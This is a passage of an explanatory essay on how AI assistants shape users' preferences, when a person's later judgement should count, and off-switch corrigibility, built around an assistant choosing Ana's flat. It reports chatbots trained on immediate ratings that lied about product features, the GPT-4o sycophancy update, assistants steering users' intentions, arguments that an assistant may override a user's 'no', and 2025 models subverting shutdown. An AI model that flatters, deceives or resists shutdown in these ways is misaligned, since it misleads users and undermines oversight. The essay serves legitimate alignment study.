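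Ammann suggests that the main difference is how far the person directs the process and can slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have stopped going to concerts at any time. The cult undermined Elsa's ability to leave. Finley's case is mixed. Nobody coerced them, but they didn't set out to like jazz, and the system may have served its owner's interests more than theirs. By this standard, Diana's trainer is easier to defend if she hired it to nudge her and can switch it off. Ana's new taste for the river is closer to Finley's love of jazz.

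Ammann presents this as a starting point, and it leaves hard cases. Someone may freely choose a medicine without knowing that it will change their personality. Other changes may be worth making even though the person can't stop halfway. Ammann accepts that insisting on legitimacy would rule out some good changes, but still favours it because the alternative risks much worse changes. Influence can also remove the wish to stop without removing the ability. For example, Finley can close the app at any time, but may no longer want to after a few weeks.

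*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user who decides deliberately whether to open something but then impulsively spends too long on it. The algorithm is designed to hold the user's attention. Suppose luxury flats hold Ana for 30 minutes and affordable ones for 10. Even if she opens every affordable listing she is shown, she has to open fewer than a third of the luxury ones before affordable listings hold her attention longer on average. She gives up some enjoyment now to get better recommendations later. Shirali proves that users who look far enough ahead can steer the algorithm like this, while those who don't end up serving its objective. A signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to reject an item, greatly reduces how far ahead users need to look.

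### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran think it neither possible nor desirable to eliminate influence, so they propose limiting it. For each step t, their method compares the person's expected preferences under the AI's policy with those under a baseline policy:

gap(t) = distance between the two expected sets of preferences.

The gap must stay below a cap at every step, and the sum of the gaps must stay within a budget. The baseline can be inaction or something else. For an AI tutor, it could be a human tutor, so that the limits apply only to influence beyond that of ordinary teaching.

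Suppose the assistant makes Ana value a riverside flat one point more than she otherwise would, and the change lasts. With a weekly check, a cap of 2 and a budget of 10, the assistant stays under the cap but uses up its budget in ten weeks, even if it never mentions the river again. Any lasting change, however small, will eventually exceed a fixed budget, and that seems too strict for an assistant that serves someone for years. The cap is meant to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits the size of the gap, so it would allow a sudden shift of 1.5 points but not a shift of 3 points spread over a year.

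Comparing expected preferences can also miss influence. If an assistant had an even chance of making Ana love the river or hate it just as strongly, her expected preference wouldn't change, so the measured gap would be zero. Carroll and colleagues' definition would count this as influence because it compares the probability of each outcome instead of the average.

A numerical limit applies equally to good and bad influence, so Kanwal and Tran add four other constraints. The AI shouldn't set a person's short-term wants against their deeper commitments. It shouldn't increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape their preferences. When it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open. Finally, the person should be able to endorse the result according to the preferences they have at the end. This last test has the same weakness as final reward, because the AI may have shaped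 the preferences used to judge the result. It relies on the other constraints to limit this.

The rule about factual errors is the most useful for Ana because it would forbid the assistant from hiding that the riverside flats flood. Kanwal and Tran leave open the size of the budget, the measure of distance and the baseline. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable for problems such as addiction, where leaving someone's preferences alone may keep them trapped.

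Someone also has to enforce the limits on how much an AI may change its user's preferences. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes "preference laundering", in which a system gradually moves users towards its own or its owner's goals and then appears to serve the users' wishes. A company that profits from such changes would be a poor choice to set the limits.

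### Can intentions escape the problem?

Mitelut and colleagues warn that an AI may steer people towards intentions it can easily satisfy, and their warning applies here too. An AI aligned in Christiano's sense wouldn't do this deliberately, but developers still have to train it, and a measure of success based on intentions can create the same incentives as one based on preferences.

Suppose Ana intends to rent a flat with a garden, and the assistant has a 40 per cent chance of finding one she can afford. If it first persuades her to give up the garden, its chance of success rises to 90 per cent. An assistant scored on whether it delivers what she intends at the time does better by persuading her, which is the problem with real-time reward. An assistant scored only on her original intention gains nothing by persuading her, but it would keep looking for a garden after she had decided for herself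 that she didn't need one, which is the problem with initial reward. In Williams and colleagues' booking tests, users similarly had a clear intention and the model learned to undermine it.

One advantage of intentions is that people usually revise them at a particular moment. The assistant can record that Ana asked for a garden on 3 March and dropped the request on 20 March, after seeing forty listings, only two of which had gardens. It can show her this record and ask whether she still wants to drop the request. When a preference shifts a little each week, there is no particular moment of change for the assistant to ask about.

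This protection is weakest when people ask the AI to form their intentions for them. Sharma and colleagues describe users who asked Claude, over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, what to say to a romantic partner, and who apparently sent its messages with few or no changes. Claude was doing what they asked, but it was also deciding what they would say. Some users who sent messages Claude had drafted later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

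## When is a person's later judgement a better guide?

The people who regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted approved of them when they sent them and changed their minds soon afterwards, and most of us would trust their later judgement. Bob, whom an AI turned into a conspiracy theorist, also changed his mind about what it showed him, but his earlier judgement seems better. If an assistant is to aim at Ana's later judgement, its designers have to decide when that judgement should outweigh her current one.

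### Future beliefs

Philosophers have studied this question most closely for beliefs. In 1984 Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle called Reflection, which says that a person's confidence in a claim should equal the confidence they expect to have in it later. If C₁(X) is their confidence in X now, C₂(X) is their confidence later, and E stands for the expected value, then

C₁(X) = E[C₂(X)].

Suppose Ana wonders whether a flat is dry, and a surveyor will report on Wednesday. A good report would make her 90 per cent confident that it is, and a bad one would leave her 30 per cent confident. If she thinks the two reports equally likely, her confidence today should be

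0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6.

If she is 80 per cent confident today, she expects the report to lower her confidence on average, so she should lower it now. Otherwise she can expect to lose money on bets. At 80 per cent, she would pay 80 pounds for a ticket that pays 100 pounds if the flat is dry. On Wednesday she would sell the ticket for either 90 or 30 pounds, so by her own forecast she loses 20 pounds on average.

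The principle fails when people expect their judgement to get worse. Ana had soup for lunch today and is certain of it. In a year she will have forgotten, and may think it only 10 per cent likely, but that gives her no reason to doubt it now. If she knows that a bottle of wine tonight will make her feel sure she can drive home safely, she should leave the car behind. Van Fraassen (1995) observed that most of the critics' examples resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the Sirens would disturb his judgement.

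A bookmaker could exploit Ana's forgetting too, by selling her a ticket for 99 pounds that pays 100 if she is right about the soup, then buying it back in a year for 10. She would lose 89 pounds even though she was right to be certain today. So the betting argument can't show by itself that a person's present belief is wrong.

In *Distorted Reflection*, Briggs (2009) limits the principle to people who are certain they will change their beliefs only by applying the rules of probability to true evidence. In *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, Spohn (2023) likewise describes van Fraassen's original principle as being about learning and other favourable changes. The surveyor's report fits this description if it is accurate, but forgetting and drinking do not. Hardly anyone could be certain of meeting Briggs's condition for a whole year, so in practice Ana has to ask how close she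 is likely to come to meeting it.

### Future desires

In 2008 Frank Arntzenius proposed a similar principle for wants, called Desire Reflection. According to this principle, someone should find an option as desirable now as they expect to find it later. Arntzenius linked the principle to Edith Piaf's song "Non, je ne regrette rien", because someone who follows the principle can't foresee regretting their own decisions.

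Desire Reflection allows tastes to change. Someone can prefer bananas today and know that tomorrow they will prefer oranges, as long as they already want an orange for tomorrow's lunch. Ana can enjoy quiet now and expect to enjoy crowds next year, but under the principle she should choose next year's flat to suit her later taste for crowds.

Foreseeable reversals of preference can cost a person money. Someone might pay ten cents today to have coffee instead of orange juice the day after tomorrow, knowing that tomorrow they will pay another ten cents to change back. They would spend twenty cents to get the juice they were going to have anyway. Arntzenius accepts that a person who foresees this can refuse the first trade, but still finds something worrying about preferences that reverse so predictably.

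A weaker version of the principle, that new information alone should never cause a reversal the person could have foreseen, is easier to defend. Suppose a friend who shares all your beliefs and values learns something relevant to your decision. The friend can't tell you what it is, but can advise you what to do. You should take the advice, and a later self who differs from you only in having learned more deserves the same trust. A 2008 blog post, *Desire Reflection*, argues that the principle for beliefs implies the principle for desires, as long as nothing like a knock on the head happens in between. Arntzenius used the principle mainly in decision theory, to object to a theory that judges an act by how good it would be to learn that one had done it.

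An assistant that knows Ana's values and has read the flood maps is in much the same position as the friend, except that it can usually tell her what it has read. But after a year in the new city, Ana will have learned more and also changed in other ways.

### Being glad afterwards

People often decide by imagining how they will feel later. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, gives the example of choosing between working on a paper and going to a film. She knows she will be glad tomorrow if she works tonight, so she concludes that she should. This seems sensible, but the same reasoning can support a bad decision, as in Harman's example of a fourteen-year-old girl considering whether to have a child now.

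1. If the girl conceives now, she will love her child and be glad that she had him.
2. Her gladness will be reasonable. She may recognise that her life would have gone better if she had waited, and still not wish that her child had never existed.
3. A principle that Harman calls Reflection for Desires says that people should already prefer what they reasonably expect to prefer later, if that later preference will be reasonable and they will be in no worse a position to judge.
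4. If the girl has decided to conceive now, the principle therefore implies that she should prefer to do so.
5. But she should prefer to wait, because she would have a better chance of an education and would be readier to be a good mother.
6. The principle is therefore false, and a preference can be reasonable later without being reasonable now.

Harman's explanation is that the girl will come to love someone she doesn't love yet. Once her child exists, it is reasonable for her to prefer the past that produced him, but before she conceives, she has no attachment to justify that preference. Beliefs may be different because they always aim at the truth, which doesn't depend on whom she loves.

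The mother can agree that waiting would have been better and still prefer the life that includes her son, without being wrong about anything. This is a reason to doubt one possible objection to the second step, that love has distorted her judgement. It is also hard to see why wishing she had a different child would make her more rational.

Another objection is that the girl would be glad either way. If she waits, she will probably have a different child in her twenties and be glad she waited. Harman agrees that the reasoning must be faulty if it can support both choices, but says this doesn't explain what is wrong with it. The girl can see that one choice would be much worse for her, although people often assume that neither choice can be a mistake if they would be glad either way.

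Asking which choice would make a person gladder doesn't help either. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and can barely make ends meet. A fifth would leave all of them considerably worse off. If Mary had the child, she would love it and be intensely glad, whereas if she didn't, she would feel only milder satisfaction at having been prudent. If she chose by the stronger feeling, she would have the child, which is the worse choice.

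Harman still thinks future gladness is usually good evidence. She would be glad to have worked on the paper because that is the better choice. But gladness is not good evidence if it is unreasonable, if it comes from misleading information or attachment to someone, or if it comes from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. One of her examples is someone who likes challenging authority but would learn to respect it in the Army Reserves, and would then be glad to have joined. Ana's move is closer to this case than to the teenager's, because her tastes may change with her surroundings.

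Harman is less sure that regret can mislead than that gladness can. She leaves open whether a reasonable aversion could make someone regret the right choice, in the way that love can make someone glad they made the wrong one. None of her examples shows that a person could be wrong to do something they would reasonably be glad to have done and would reasonably regret not doing.

### When to defer to a later self

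These arguments suggest that Ana should defer to her later judgement, meaning let it settle the matter, when three conditions are met. She must know more later than she does now. She must not have lost relevant information or the ability to use it, for example by forgetting or drinking. And the choice she is judging must not itself have made her approve of it, as having the child does in Harman's example.

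That last condition needs qualifying. Harman would be glad she worked on her paper only if she did work on it, so in a sense her choice causes her approval too. But she would approve because the choice turned out well by standards she already had. A later judgement is less trustworthy when the choice has changed the standards or attachments that the judgement is based on.

Ana can test for this by imagining how another Ana, who made the opposite choice, would judge it. Suppose one Ana moved, the other stayed, and they compared their experiences. If both agreed that the commute in the new city was exhausting, that judgement wouldn't be a result of having moved. If each preferred her own life, that would be weak evidence of which choice was better.

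Applied strictly, this condition would exclude too much. Daniel, in Ammann's example, learned to love jazz by going to concerts, so his choice to attend produced his approval. But he may also have learned to hear something in the music that he had missed before, so his later verdict has some weight, even if it can't settle whether the concerts were a good use of his time.

The table applies the conditions to four verdicts that Ana might reach after a year in the new city.

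| Ana's verdict | Has she learned something relevant? | Has she lost something relevant? | Did the choice produce her verdict? | How much weight should it have? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The flat is too damp in winter | Yes | No | No | A great deal |
| The assistant asked too many questions | Very little | Yes, she has forgotten how undecided she was | No | Less than what she said at the time |
| She is glad she moved | Yes | No | Partly, through new friends and tastes | Some |
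| She is glad the assistant put riverside flats first | A little | No | Partly, because its lists gave her the taste | Little |

Her gladness about moving is the hardest to assess. In the earlier example, staying was worth 10 to her, while moving was worth 4 beforehand and 12 afterwards. Suppose 3 of the extra 8 points come from learning that the job is more interesting than she expected, and the other 5 from friendships and habits she formed in the city. If she defers only to what she will have learned, moving is worth 4 + 3 = 7, so she should stay. If 7 of the 8 points came from learning, moving would be worth 11, so she should go.

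Leaving out the other points doesn't mean her future friendships are worthless. The original 4 should include them to the extent that she already cares about making friends. But nobody can observe how the 8 points divide. Ana could estimate part of the split by spending a weekend in the city, talking to her future colleagues, and seeing how far her rating rises before she has any ties there.

A person looking back can also mistake a bad result for a bad decision. If the assistant checked the neighbours carefully and a drummer moved in a month later, Ana would be unhappy with the flat even though the assistant had chosen well. A single complaint is weak evidence about the assistant's judgement, but complaints about many flats would be stronger.

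### Rating advice after the outcome

Developers face a practical version of this question when they decide when to ask users for ratings. Suppose Ana would rate the assistant 5 out of 5 for finding her a quiet flat and 1 for a noisy one. If it says that a noisy street is quiet and she is 90 per cent convinced, she expects the flat to deserve

0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6.

If the AI tells her the truth, she turns down the flat and gives the AI a 3 for saving her time. The lie therefore scores higher than the truth, 4.6 to 3, if she rates the AI immediately, but lower, 1 to 3, if she rates it after her first night in the flat.

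*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether waiting for the outcome removes this reward for lying. The method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, uses a language model to simulate what a customer would do after receiving advice and how that would turn out. A rater sees the simulated outcome before judging the advice. Even an inaccurate simulation can reduce the incentive to deceive. As long as its errors don't depend on what the assistant said, the assistant can't gain by making the customer too optimistic.

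The researchers trained small open models to advise on shopping, restaurants and university courses. Each shopping task offered three products, and only the chatbot could see their full details. The customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. A larger model played the customers and rated the advice, producing 11,000 comparisons for each kind of advice. One version of the training used ratings given straight after the conversation, and another used ratings given after the simulated outcome.

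The researchers also measured how well the customer actually did. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that failed the requirement scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying 400 pounds when 300 was enough scored 0.75. In the shopping tests, training on immediate ratings made customers more satisfied while this score fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot trained this way claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The version trained on hindsight ratings correctly said that none of the televisions had it.

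Liang and colleagues then tested two shopping chatbots with 200 people. Half used one trained on immediate ratings, and half used one trained with hindsight. Participants asked about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

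| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Average rating afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score for how well the customer did | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People at first rated the two chatbots almost the same, so a developer who collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, people's first ratings also did not correlate significantly with how well they had done.

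For advice of this kind, the results strongly favour training on ratings given after the outcome. The study meets the conditions for deferring to later judgement almost perfectly, because buyers learned one relevant fact, had little time to forget anything, and wanted the same resolution before and after. But nobody in it came to like a product because they had bought it, so the results don't show how far to trust Ana's gladness after a year.

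Even in shopping, people can miss some mistakes in hindsight. Participants who bought nothing received no new information before their second rating, so they wouldn't have found out if the chatbot had wrongly talked them out of a suitable television. Williams and colleagues' booking model learned to discourage people in a similar way, so developers would also need to show users what they had missed.

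### The GPT-4o update

An update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, shows what can happen when a company relies on immediate approval from real users. OpenAI released the update over 24 and 25 April 2025. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

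The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery. The update did well on the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it first seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because of the positive response from users. OpenAI's release process included no test specifically for sycophancy.

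OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. The episode supports the criticism of short-term feedback, since immediate approval helped persuade OpenAI to release a model that it withdrew within days. It is weaker evidence for relying more on long-term satisfaction, because OpenAI had changed several things at once and its accounts don't compare the same users' ratings at different times.

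Long-term satisfaction would also be a poor measure if flattery changed what people wanted from an assistant, because someone who had come to depend on constant agreement might still be satisfied months later. The expert testers noticed a problem before release, and a later rating from the user can't replace that kind of independent check.

### Ratings from real conversations

Sharma and colleagues' 2026 study of Claude gives more direct evidence about real users, including people who had apparently acted on Claude's advice. The study used the user-rated conversations mentioned earlier, more than 500,000 of them from late 2024 to late 2025. Sharma and colleagues also checked these for signs that a conversation had already distorted someone's beliefs, value judgements or actions.

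Riskier conversations generally got better ratings than average. Ratings were worse than average when users appeared to have acted against their own values or adopted value judgements that weren't their own, but still better than average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Sharma and colleagues describe people who came to believe elaborate conspiracy theories and then ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Most expressed continued belief rather than regret.

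Hindsight ratings can correct some mistakes but repeat others, which complicates the case for using them. Someone who sends a message drafted by Claude may see the recipient's reaction and realise that the words were wrong. But someone who adopts a conspiracy theory from a conversation may interpret whatever happens next as confirmation, and so become worse at judging the conversation even as they gain experience.

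The low ratings from people who had acted against their values are also weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers often identified these cases because the users expressed regret, so the ratings were likely to be low. They would have missed people who regretted a message but never told Claude. The ratings covered whole conversations, and the study couldn't show how the same users would have rated a different reply. In its own summary of the research, Anthropic adds that people who rate conversations may not be typical and probably give ratings more often after very good or very bad ones.

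The researchers had a reward model choose the best of up to 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts. This hardly changed how often the chosen reply risked distorting the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, so the reward model did not simply reproduce users' approval. Training on users' immediate reactions alone could therefore be worse than current practice, but current practice may not be enough to solve the problem.

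Other research cited by Sharma and colleagues also gives reason to look beyond immediate reactions. Two sets of randomised trials from 2025 studied people who used AI over a sustained period, and neither found a clear long-term benefit to their well-being. In one, people readily followed an AI's personal advice but were no better off. Measuring well-being is different from asking people whether they still approve of the advice, and could show that it didn't help them even if they did approve.

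Sharma and colleagues suggest training on long-term outcomes and having assistants check in with users occasionally. A check-in after Ana's first winter would be a good way to find out whether the flat was warm. If the assistant had wrongly convinced her that her old friends were conspiring against her, asking whether she was still glad of its advice would be much less useful. To discover that mistake, someone would have to check the claim against evidence that didn't come from Ana or the assistant.

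## Should the AI wait for that judgement or predict it?

An assistant can ask Ana about the flat after her first winter there, but it has to do something about the lease this week. It could respect the judgement she hasn't made yet either by leaving the decision open until she has judged the flat, or by predicting her judgement and acting on that prediction now.

The assistant can wait for only some judgements. Ana can decide by Friday whether she wants the flat, before anyone signs anything. But she can't judge a winter there unless she takes the flat, so the assistant must either predict that judgement or find an inexpensive way for her to try the place.

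### The off-switch game

The standard argument for waiting comes from a simple assistance game in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). A robot aims to do what is best for a person but is uncertain how much a particular action is worth to her. It can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch, switch itself off, which is worth 0 to her, or propose the action and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

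Suppose signing the lease is worth +10 to Ana with probability 0.6, because she will move and like the flat. With probability 0.4 it is worth −20, because she will stay where she is and owe rent on a flat she doesn't need. The assistant's choices are worth:

sign now: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2  
drop the flat: 0  
ask Ana, if she always judges correctly: 0.6 × 10 = 6  
ask Ana, if she is wrong a fifth of the time: 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.2

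Asking is valuable because Ana's answer depends on what the lease is worth to her. If the assistant were instead switched off at random half the time, waiting would be worth half of −2, or −1, which is worse than dropping the flat. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always judges correctly, a robot never does worse by waiting, and does strictly better if it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

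When the person makes mistakes, the result depends on how confident the robot is. In the table, the gains and losses are the same as before, and Ana is wrong a fifth of the time.

| Probability that signing is good for her | Sign now | Ask Ana | Drop the flat | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −14 | −1.6 | 0 | Drop |
| 0.6 | −2 | 3.2 | 0 | Ask |
| 0.8 | 4 | 5.6 | 0 | Ask |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 7.4 | 0 | Sign |

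The assistant does better to trust its own estimate over her answer when the probability is above about 0.89 or below one third. In the first case it signs without asking her, and in the second it drops the flat without asking.

Sometimes the AI should act without waiting for the person's judgement. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. They assume that people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops that assumption and covers any pattern of human error and any beliefs the robot might have. It finds that five statistics are enough to determine what the robot does.

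A designer can't solve the problem by making the robot doubt everything. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot that was less certain than its evidence justified was more willing to wait but did less good, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. An assistant that assumed it couldn't tell which of forty flats its user would like would be easy to correct but of little help in finding a home.

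### Why uncertainty doesn't guarantee deference

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows that even a small error rate in the user's answers can stop an assistant from asking. In his example, an assistant is considering booking an expensive hotel for its user. It treats every value from −10 to 90 as equally likely, so booking is worth 40 on average. There is a 0.9 probability that the user wants the hotel, in which case the average value is 45. Otherwise it is −5. If the user always answers correctly, asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, only half a point more than booking without asking.

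Now suppose that the answer is misleading with probability ε. The line may be bad, or the user may be lying or deceiving herself. Asking is then worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε.

This falls below 40 when ε is more than about 1.2 per cent. One can construct a similar case for any error rate above zero by making the assistant more confident.

If the error rate is 2 per cent and the user says no, the assistant should think it about 84 per cent likely that she really doesn't want the hotel. But booking would lose her only 5 on average if that is true, and gain her 45 if it isn't, so booking is still worth about 2.8 on average. By its own calculation, the assistant should listen to her and then book the hotel anyway. Neth concludes that wanting to learn what someone thinks is different from letting them decide.

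He also doubts that every AI would seek information. A system that gives extra weight to the worst case may avoid information that could mislead it. The theorem that free information never hurts also assumes that the system is certain to update its beliefs by the exact rules of probability, which often takes too much computation to be practical.

One could reply that an assistant shouldn't always obey people who make mistakes. Neth accepts that the assistant is behaving rationally given its beliefs, but those beliefs may be strange. The off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from specifying exactly what people want, but specifying the right starting beliefs seems just as hard.

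In the case of Ana's lease, signing without asking is 1.1 points better than asking if the assistant is right to be 95 per cent confident, but 5.2 points worse if it should have been only 60 per cent confident. An assistant would ask if it saw more than about a 17 per cent chance that it was overconfident in this way, but an overconfident assistant is unlikely to recognise that chance.

Neth proves only that deference isn't guaranteed, not how often an AI would fail to defer. He argues that misleading signals are common enough to make failure a real possibility, and that a single failure could be disastrous if the AI's action can't be undone. His example, borrowed from Stuart Russell, is a plan to stop climate change that turns the sky orange for ever.

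Two other results weaken the case for relying on uncertainty. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that when the person and the AI each know things the other doesn't, the AI can do best by not asking, even if the person is perfectly rational. For example, Ana might sensibly refuse a flat that looks dreadful in the photographs because she doesn't know what the assistant learned by inspecting it. In this case the assistant can tell her, but it can't always put what it knows into a form she can use.

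The other problem arises once the AI has learned everything it expects to learn. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates it with an AI that is certain it should fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, but unsure which colour that is. Similarly, an assistant could be wrongly certain that Ana should move and still ask her which flat she prefers.

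A designer could respond by making deference a separate priority that doesn't depend on the AI being unsure. Benavoli and colleagues propose a lexical ordering, in which the AI first identifies the options that obey an instruction to shut down, then compares only those by usefulness. No amount of confidence or expected benefit can then outweigh the instruction. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also separates the reasons for accepting correction from the reasons for doing the task, and offers a guarantee for a version of the off-switch game.

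This answers much of Neth's objection, though it means the assistant will obey some mistaken instructions. But an assistant that always obeys Ana when she says "stop" could still sign without asking her while she is asleep, and it wouldn't have disobeyed her. Designers also have to build this priority into the system. Benavoli and colleagues cite an experiment in which several leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most models resisted shutdown more often when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt, which is supposed to take precedence over what users say.

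### What waiting costs

The basic game has no penalty for waiting. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) considers a version that subtracts a penalty from the value of deferring. In the lease example, asking Ana is worthwhile only if the penalty is smaller than the difference in value between asking and the next best choice. That difference is 3.2 points when the assistant is 60 per cent confident and 1.6 when it is 80 per cent confident.

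In a busy rental market, asking often risks losing the flat. Suppose there is an even chance that another tenant takes it while Ana is thinking. Asking is then worth half as much. At 60 per cent confidence it is worth 1.6, which is still better than signing or dropping the flat. At 80 per cent it is worth 2.8, and signing now, which is worth 4, becomes the better choice.

The game also treats stopping as harmless, which is often untrue. If this is the last affordable flat before the job starts, Ana could lose the job if the assistant drops it. If dropping the flat were worth −5 on average, signing at −2 would be the less bad choice for an assistant that couldn't reach her. Switching off a car on a motorway or a machine giving someone medicine can also do harm.

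Reversible steps can reduce the loss from waiting. If the landlord will reserve the flat for a week with free cancellation, the assistant can hold it and leave the choice to Ana. At 60 per cent confidence, this raises the value of asking from 1.6 points to its full 3.2, so a reservation fee would be worth paying if it were equivalent to less than 1.6 points. Economists use the term "option value" for the value of keeping a choice available.

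Asking can also be less necessary when a decision is reversible. Suppose the lease lets Ana leave after a month, so that a mistake loses her 2 points instead of 20. At 60 per cent confidence, signing is now worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 2 = 5.2, while asking Ana is worth about 4.6 if she is wrong a fifth of the time. The assistant could reasonably sign and tell her straight away, if she has allowed it to make commitments of that size. After a month in the flat, she could also judge it from experience, and the assistant would no longer have to predict her judgement.

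A step is reversible in practice only if somebody is likely to reverse it. Free cancellation doesn't protect Ana if she forgets the deadline, so the assistant should arrange for the reservation to lapse unless she confirms it. Several small steps can also add up to a large one. The assistant might reserve a flat, give notice on the old one and move her dentist's appointment. Ana could undo each of these, but undoing them all would take her a week if she decided to stay. The reservation could also influence her decision, if she starts choosing curtains for the new flat.

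### Extrapolating what a person wants

Instead of waiting, an AI could try to predict what the person would decide if they were in a better position to judge. The best-known proposal of this kind is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). It is mainly about what an extremely powerful AI should do for all of humanity, but it begins with an example about one man, Fred.

Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks it contains one. The diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says Fred's decision is box A but his volition is box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. A helper who knows this could tell Fred, let him look inside both boxes, hand him box B, or secretly move the diamond into box A. Any of these should get him the diamond, so knowing his volition doesn't settle how to help him.

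Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, lists three ways to extrapolate one person's volition. The AI can imagine what the person would want if they knew more, had more arguments to consider, or had more self-knowledge and perhaps self-control. Ana, for example, might hear about the freight trains, have a long talk with a friend who regretted moving, or discover that she wants the new job mainly to impress a former colleague.

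Ideal-adviser theories in philosophy, such as the one Peter Railton developed in the 1980s, similarly define what is good for a person as what a fully informed and rational version of that person would want for them as they actually are. For example, a perfectly calm Ana might be happy to live above a bar, but she would advise the real Ana, who wakes at every noise, to live somewhere else.

Yudkowsky didn't expect an AI to act on every extrapolation. He suggested three rough measures of when it goes wrong:

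- Spread: the result is unpredictable. Ana might choose the new job in half the ways her thinking could go and her present job in the other half.
- Muddle: the person contradicts themselves. Ana would complain about missing her friends if she moved and about missing her chance if she stayed.
- Distance: the result is hard to explain to the present person. Ana would accept the point about the trains at once, but she might need years of experience to understand some other conclusion.

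If the AI finds too much spread or muddle, Yudkowsky wants it to leave the problem pending and ask a programmer, or to shut down safely, rather than guess. Where people's future depends on decisions they haven't made, he wants it to keep their options open. So his forecasting AI would also wait on a question like Ana's choice of job.

He also wants the AI to trust a predicted "stop" more than a predicted "do this". If a plan would horrify a distant future self, that is a good reason to pause, even if nobody can yet explain why. The AI needs much stronger evidence before it acts on a plan that would delight that self but that nobody understands. This is sensible for Ana's lease, but the assistant has to be careful about what counts as stopping. If it declines to sign, she can still sign tomorrow, but if it cancels the search, she could lose the flat for good.

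Yudkowsky thinks that in everyday life, a friend should extrapolate someone's wishes only as far as that person would readily agree. If the person has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept that, because people are bad at predicting what others would want and too inclined to run their lives. He thinks a powerful AI needs different precautions, since explaining why a wish was deadly and then granting it would not be much help. An assistant that books flats seems much closer to the friend than to the powerful AI.

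### Which idealised Ana?

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) examines the view that what is valuable for a person depends on what an idealised version of them would value. He had found the view attractive, but argues that it can't provide the authoritative standard some people want from it.

The first difficulty is choosing the idealisation. If an AI's goal is written somewhere in its code, an engineer can give the AI more knowledge and check that the goal hasn't changed. People don't have their values written down separately like this. Their beliefs, habits and feelings are tangled together, and the idealisation is supposed to turn them into a coherent set of values. On this view, the person's real values are whatever the idealisation produces, so nobody can check the result against them.

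Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. Whether her idealised self is an egoist or an altruist then depends on whether that self has read the novel. She might call the change brainwashing before reading it, even though she would say afterwards that the novel had opened her eyes. "Full information" would seem to include the novel, but that doesn't show that she ought to accept its effect on her.

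An assistant could face a milder version of this. One idealised version of Ana has spent a month shadowing her future boss, and another has spent the month with her oldest friends. Both have learned only true things, but the first wants to move and the second wants to stay. If the assistant picks one as the better judge, it largely makes Ana's choice for her.

The present person may also reject the result. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. It shows him its ideal world, which is full of light bouncing off tiny machines, and admits that it can't explain the appeal to him. He could create that world or one of happy puppies playing in the grass, and the larger self insists that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith would agree if he went through the same changes, but he can't tell from that whether they would give him insight or turn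 him into something alien.

These objections are strongest when the idealisation changes the person greatly. Carlsmith accepts that people can make mistakes about how to get what they already value, as does a man devoted to a puppy that is really an unconscious robot. Almost any reasonable idealisation would correct that mistake, just as almost any would keep Ana away from the freight trains. His other examples, such as a woman who wishes she didn't want a colleague to fail, require someone to decide which of the person's attitudes should take priority.

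An assistant might therefore run several idealisations and act only where they agree, as it could with a set of utility functions. Somebody would still have to choose which idealisations to include. Carlsmith concludes that hypothetical selves have authority over a person only if the person gives it to them. Ana could tell the assistant to go by what she would think after a night's sleep and a look at the building's repair records, and to ignore what she would think after a month with a persuasive letting agent.

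### A holiday and a break-up

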